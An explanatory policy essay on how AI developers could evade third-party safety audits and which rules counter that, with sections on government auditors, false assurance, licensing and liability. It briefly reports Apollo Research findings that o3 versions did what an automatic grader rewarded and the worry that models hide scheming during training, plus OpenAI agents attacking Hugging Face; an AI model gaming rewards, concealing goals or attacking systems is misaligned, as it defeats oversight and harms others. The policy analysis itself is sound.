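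It is easier to delay a model before release, when nobody depends on it. A law could forbid a release until an auditor confirms that the company finished the tests it promised, so that officials don't have to act to stop the release. But each week of delay would then cost the company a lot of money, and it would put more pressure on the auditor to sign. This makes the rule risky if the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

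Stopping a training run is harder, because outsiders may not know that it is happening. Compute accounting and access during training would both help. MINT Lab describes a proposal by Apollo Research for outsiders to examine unfinished versions of a model, the data used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a model may start to work secretly against its developers halfway through training and then learn to hide it, so tests of the finished model would find nothing.

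Apollo has some evidence that behaviour changes during training. It examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run without safety training, after giving them extra training for the experiment. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version did what an automatic grader rewarded, instead of what the developers wanted, 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. Apollo has a stake in the idea because it wants to carry out such assessments itself. Its proposal would give outsiders information but no power to halt a training run.

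The European Union already has part of this power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine the developer if it refuses. The law's wording concerns models on the market, so it is less clear whether the Commission could halt a training run.

In November, California's advisers proposed an emergency shutdown power for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, CalMatters reported. They also want developers to prove they can shut their models down, and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. An indifferent company might avoid the shutdown by promising to fix the problem itself and then doing as little as possible. The state would need someone inside the company, or reliable records, to detect this.

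### Should the government do the auditing?

Several of these rules are easier to apply if the auditor works for the government. A company can't replace a government auditor with a more lenient one, and officials can have legal powers to enter buildings, demand records and stop sales.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared who does the auditing in nine regulated areas, including aircraft safety, medical software, the accounts of listed companies and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. They scored each area on factors such as how much harm a failure could do to outsiders, how hard it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in areas with high scores, most clearly in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity.

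For AI, they recommend that government bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to the inside of a model, because the risks are large and the information is sensitive. Private auditors, under public supervision, would examine management and security and test models from the outside. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of government staff.

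Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they describe how these industries work and don't measure whether the industries' audits succeed. They assume that an arrangement tends to be effective when it suits the conditions in its industry. Governments may have chosen public auditors for dangerous industries because voters demanded them after accidents, whether or not private auditors would have done worse. In the nuclear example, the company's own staff help collect the evidence, which is a limit of public auditing.

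Government auditors have failed against companies that controlled the evidence. The FAA relied on what Boeing told it, and the EPA ran tests that Volkswagen's software could recognise. Public bodies are also slow to hire, usually pay less than AI companies, and can lose their funding after an election. A private auditor with a good reputation might resign in protest, whereas an official may have to follow a minister's orders.

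Who employs the auditor matters less than who chooses the auditor, controls the evidence and reads the full report. A state could assign private auditors, pay them from a levy, give them a legal right of entry, and have its own staff repeat some of their work. The company then couldn't pick a lenient auditor, and the state wouldn't need to recruit hundreds of specialists at once.

The table lists the main forms of evasion with the rules that counter each one. The last column shows the situation in December 2026, before the audit duty in Illinois begins.

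| What the company does | Rule that counters it | Strength of the evidence | In any AI law in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a lenient auditor | Someone else chooses and pays the auditor, and a second party rechecks the work | Strong for pollution audits in Gujarat; untested for AI | No |
| Promises very little in its safety framework | An outside body writes the standard | Good evidence that vague standards fail; little on the remedy | Partly: the EU sets duties for developers, but in general terms |
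| Tidies up before a visit | Unannounced inspections and penalties for obstruction | Strong that random inspections help; mixed on whether surprise matters | No duty for auditors to make surprise visits |
| Gives the auditor a different model | Comparing two sources, or hardware that identifies the model | Laboratory studies and small trials | Partly: the European Commission can demand access to a model |
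| Hides models or training runs | Compute accounting and continuous monitoring | Mostly proposals | No |
| Relies on an auditor who skips the work | A supervisor that inspects auditors | Moderate, from finance; KPMG's use of leaked plans shows how it can fail | Not yet: California's rules for auditors start to apply from 2027 |
| Forges records and relies on staff to keep quiet | Whistleblower protection and rewards | Moderate for rewards; protection alone often fails | Protection in California and the EU; no rewards |
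| Lets executives avoid knowing about problems | Personal certification by the people who approve a release | Weak | No |
| Pays the fine and releases the model anyway | Power to delay, restrict or withdraw a model | Moderate, from individual cases | Yes, in the EU for models on the market; no clear power over training runs |

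## Is an audit that can be defeated better than no audit?

When Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in 2028, large AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who will judge them against safety frameworks the developers wrote. A company that does not care about safety will probably be able to pass. Legislators elsewhere have to decide whether to copy this rule. A weak audit could even do harm if people relax once a company has passed.

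### The false-assurance argument

The argument that a weak audit is worse than none has four premises:

1. A company that does not care about safety can pass.
2. Customers, voters and lawmakers take a pass as a sign that the company is safe.
3. They then take fewer precautions, put off stricter rules or reduce the company's liability.
4. This does more harm than the audit prevents.

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses the term "audit-washing" for a company taking credit for an audit that checked very little. The 2026 essay *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that audits for algorithmic bias create a false sense that someone has dealt with the problem. Apollo Research, itself an auditor, concedes in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that audits could do more harm than good by creating false confidence, though it expects careful communication and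 better tests to prevent this.

The first premise is true of most audits that AI companies face now, but an audit that is easy to pass may still catch a company that gets careless. If a company fools its auditor four times out of five, and each yearly audit is independent, it has about a 49 percent chance of failing at least once in three years (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). The evidence on how the public and lawmakers react when a company passes is more mixed.

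### Do people trust a pass too much?

Even when an audit is conducted honestly, passing it shows less than a reader may assume. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explains that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test's specific settings. OpenAI made a similar point about its own models on December 3, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). Bogen (2025) also warns in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, that people use "auditing" and "evaluation" interchangeably, so a company could describe two days of testing as an audit.

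Certificates can also attract the companies that least deserve them. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and found that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. A dishonest shop could use the seal to win customers, while a well-known, honest one had little need of it. California's voluntary scheme for recognised auditors could attract AI companies in the same way. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring every large developer to have an audit.

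Warning people about an auditor's conflicts of interest may not make them more careful. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a review of research on disclosure, describes a study in which patients learned about their doctors' financial ties to the healthcare industry. They became more aware of the ties but trusted the doctors as much as before. The review also covers a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, in which people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was high. When advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people guessing didn't discount the advice enough. Illinois auditors must also disclose their conflicts of interest, and readers of their reports may make the same mistake. Professional investors and regulators may respond differently from the people in these studies, though, and nobody seems to have run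 such a study with AI audits.

Some customers may know that an audit is weak and not mind. Scholl points out that people who buy a building want strict fire rules because they could lose the building, whereas some buyers of AI may prefer an auditor who demands little, because much of the harm would fall on other people. A bank that buys a risky model might welcome a clean report to show its own regulator, even if its staff distrust the auditor.

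### Does a weak audit keep out stronger rules?

The best evidence that weak oversight can displace stronger oversight comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less eager for strict regulation when they heard that companies had joined a fairly modest voluntary programme, but only if nearly every company in the industry had joined. In an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra suggested that some companies regulate themselves in order to weaken support for strict regulation.

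The White House accord nearly meets that condition, because six of the largest American AI companies signed it. According to NPR, it signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. But the Trump administration had opposed state AI laws before the accord was signed, so the accord may not have changed the administration's position.

Other research found the opposite effect. Dana and Nadler (2019) found that when companies announce that they are adopting a contested practice, such as selling only cage-free eggs, support for laws requiring it can increase, possibly because the announcement makes people notice a problem. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supported voluntary safety frameworks because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have serious reservations if he expected the reverse.

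So far, events have mostly supported him. Several states have since made voluntary frameworks mandatory. Illinois legislators modelled their bill on New York's and California's 2025 laws and added audits, which those laws lacked, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Jefferson Public Radio cites a spring 2026 survey in which about three in four Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. But no developer has yet passed an audit under these laws, so nobody knows whether a series of clean audit reports would reduce this support.

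*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. One reason is that people come to earn a living from them. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, notes that policymakers' interest has already created a fast-growing audit business. If Illinois later wanted state inspectors to do the work, the firms selling private audits would have a reason to object.

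Whether an audit reduces a company's liability depends on how legislators write the law. Goodman and Trehu (2023) observe in *Algorithmic Auditing* that an audit can be a condition for immunity from lawsuits, but also a basis for enforcing consumer-protection law. For example, if a company advertises its products as "independently audited" when the auditor examined only one chatbot, a regulator could sue it for misleading customers. Legislators can require audits without giving companies legal credit for passing them, so this part of the false-assurance argument is a reason to draft the law carefully, not to drop audits.

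### What a defeatable audit can still do

Many faults in a complicated system are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those developers had agreed to the tests and presumably wanted to know about any problems. But even a company that does not care about safety will fix a fault if the repair is cheap, and it can't do so until someone finds the fault.

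Audits may also help employees who care about safety. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a developer with only about ten employees who worry seriously about losing control of AI. They have little influence, so they can carry out only safety measures that barely inconvenience their colleagues. If the law requires an audit, they can tell a manager that the auditor will ask for a missing test, which is a stronger argument than saying they are worried.

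Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that compulsory assessments can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes, because organisations tend to do the minimum when they only want to satisfy a legal requirement. A company that doesn't care about safety wouldn't have offered that support anyway, so the loss would be at careful companies, where engineers who used to speak freely with evaluators might start checking every answer with a lawyer.

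An audit also makes lying riskier if it forces the company to involve more people. Suppose each person who knows about a deception has an independent 3 percent chance of reporting it. If two managers agree to skip a test, the chance that at least one reports it is about 6 percent. If an auditor demands logs and the managers need eight engineers to forge them, the chance rises to about 26 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). But this works only if the requirement is specific enough that the company can't claim to have met it without lying, unlike a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

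False statements to an auditor can also help a prosecutor later. Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had meant to hurt passengers or patients. Without an audit, a prosecutor might have to show that an AI company's testing was careless, which experts would dispute. If the company signed a false statement for an auditor, showing that the statement was false may be enough. Most of this benefit comes after the harm, though, and it depends on an official willing to bring the case.

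The record of AI audits so far is a poor guide to what company-paid audits will achieve. Raji and colleagues list lawsuits, congressional hearings and withdrawn products that followed outside investigations of algorithms, but journalists, academics and campaigners carried out many of those investigations without the companies' permission. Raji and colleagues conclude that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account. They argue that an audit may be no different in practice from the company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor sees and faces few consequences afterwards.

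### How long does it take to fix a weak rule?

Some supporters see weak audits as a start. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, propose compulsory audits under government supervision. They expect a "virtuous cycle" in which the public learns to value audits and legislators require more of them.

The industry group TechNet objected to starting this way in Illinois, arguing that the state would make private auditors reach "highly subjective" conclusions without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, CBS News reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. People who think the audits will be too weak make much the same complaint about vague standards, but they would respond by making the standards stricter.

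American drug law shows that a weak rule can be useful before anyone strengthens it. In 1937 a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling it after 60 days if the FDA hadn't objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative. She kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thousands of children were born with these defects in other countries, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress made companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

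Kelsey worked for the government and did not depend on the company for business. An auditor hired by the company might have lost the contract after the second delay. Her case therefore supports weak rules enforced by independent officials more than it supports weak private audits.

After a disaster, reform has taken anything from months to more than a decade.

| Failure | What existed before | What changed | Delay |
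|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | A ban on mislabelled medicines | Companies had to show that new drugs were safe | About 8 months |
| Air collision over the Grand Canyon, 1956 | Federal air safety rules since 1926 | A new aviation agency with wider powers | About 2 years |
| Enron, 2001 | Compulsory audits since the 1930s | Outside inspection of auditors | About 8 months until the law passed |
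| Mortgage ratings, 2008 | Rating agencies recognised by the government | Closer supervision, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies | About 2 years |
| PIP breast implants, 2010 | Private certification | Surprise visits compulsory across the EU under a new law | About 11 years |

Congress acted as quickly in 1938, when there was no drug approval system, as it did in 2002, when accountants had been auditing listed companies for decades. So having a weak system doesn't clearly make reform faster. It may make reform easier to carry out, because after Enron the new supervisor had existing firms and working papers to inspect. But Congress created that supervisor almost 70 years after it first required the audits.

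Reform can also leave the main problem unsolved. In 2010 the Senate voted to have an official board assign rating agencies to certain bonds, so that banks couldn't pick lenient agencies, but the final law ordered a study instead. The table also leaves out weak systems that nobody reformed, which are harder to find.

Even eight months may be too long for AI. If a model helps someone start a pandemic or escapes human control, a better audit law the following year won't undo the damage. Brundage and colleagues say the ultimate success of AI auditing would be to make AI much safer without needing a catastrophe first.

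Smaller incidents may provide the push instead. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without injuring anyone. By the end of September, California's governor had asked for stronger laws and six companies had signed the White House accord. Politicians responded faster than in any of the cases in the table, but they produced nothing that a company has to obey.

### A worked example

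Suppose six developers have yearly audits. Without audits, a careful developer would cause an average of $20 million in damage a year through honest mistakes, and an indifferent one would cause $100 million. The auditor finds a quarter of each careful developer's problems, which cuts the damage each causes to $15 million. Indifferent developers defeat the audit and change nothing. All six pass, and the public worries less. Hospitals use the models for riskier tasks and legislators postpone stricter rules, which raises the damage from every developer by 10 percent.

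With audits, a careful developer causes $16.5 million of damage, $3.5 million less than without them, and an indifferent developer causes $110 million, $10 million more. If one of the six developers is indifferent, audits reduce total damage by $7.5 million a year (5 × 3.5 − 10). If two are indifferent, audits increase it by $6 million a year (2 × 10 − 4 × 3.5).

More generally, let s be the share of indifferent developers and r the increase in damage when people relax. The audits do more good than harm if

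(1 − s)(5 − 15r) > 100rs.

The middle column below gives the share of indifferent developers above which the audits do harm. The last column gives the same threshold if the audit also cuts the damage from indifferent developers by 5 percent before people relax, perhaps because those developers fix the faults that cost the least to correct.

| Increase in damage when people relax | Audit has no effect on indifferent developers | Audit cuts their damage by 5% |
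|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | Audits never do harm |
| 5% | 46% | Audits never do harm |
| 10% | 26% | 44% |
| 20% | 9% | 13% |

If people relax enough to raise damage by more than a third, the audits in the middle column do harm even when every developer is careful. Indifferent developers cause most of the damage, so a small effect on them matters a lot. A legislator who can't stop these developers from passing may therefore still achieve something by adding a few requirements that take some real work to meet.

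These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much people relax after an AI audit. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues measured support for regulation, which is only one part of r. The example also treats damage as money that can be added up. Someone who fears human extinction would not accept a slightly higher chance of it in return for fewer ordinary accidents.

### Pauses, licences and liability

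People with that fear often want to stop the most dangerous work instead of auditing it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. If nobody knows how to make such a system safe, an auditor has no adequate standard to check it against.

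A pause would still need inspectors, because an indifferent company would continue training in secret if it expected to gain. But their job would be simpler than a safety auditor's, because a large training run needs many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a poor safety test. The main objections to a pause are that people would lose the benefits of better AI, and that developers in countries outside the agreement could continue training.

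Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a powerful model until officials approve. A company that withholds evidence from an Illinois auditor can keep selling its model while lawyers argue, whereas one that needs a licence has to wait. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that September. Apollo Research argued in 2023 that regulators should eventually have the power to enforce safety standards on the advice of auditors, because there is little point in audits that lead to no action. Critics of licensing worry that it would protect established developers from new competitors who can't afford the process.

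The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. If it had enough staff to evaluate eight models a year and developers released twelve, four would go out without a finished evaluation, and a company indifferent to safety could time its release for a busy month. The Institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

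Strict liability would make a company pay for the harm its AI causes, however careful it had been. Passing an audit would not reduce what the company owed, and the company would have a reason to look for dangers that no auditor had thought of. The hypothetical developer in the deterrence calculation would save $40 million by skipping tests but add $50 million of expected damage, so under strict liability it would run the tests.

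This fails for the largest disasters because no company can pay for them. If skipping the same tests adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected damage is $1 billion. But a company that can pay at most $30 billion expects to lose only $30 million, so it skips the tests.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, who also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposed a partial answer in 2024. When an AI system causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company risked. A developer whose agents broke into one firm's computers might then pay for much more than the repairs. An audit report could help the court by showing how much the developer knew about the danger.
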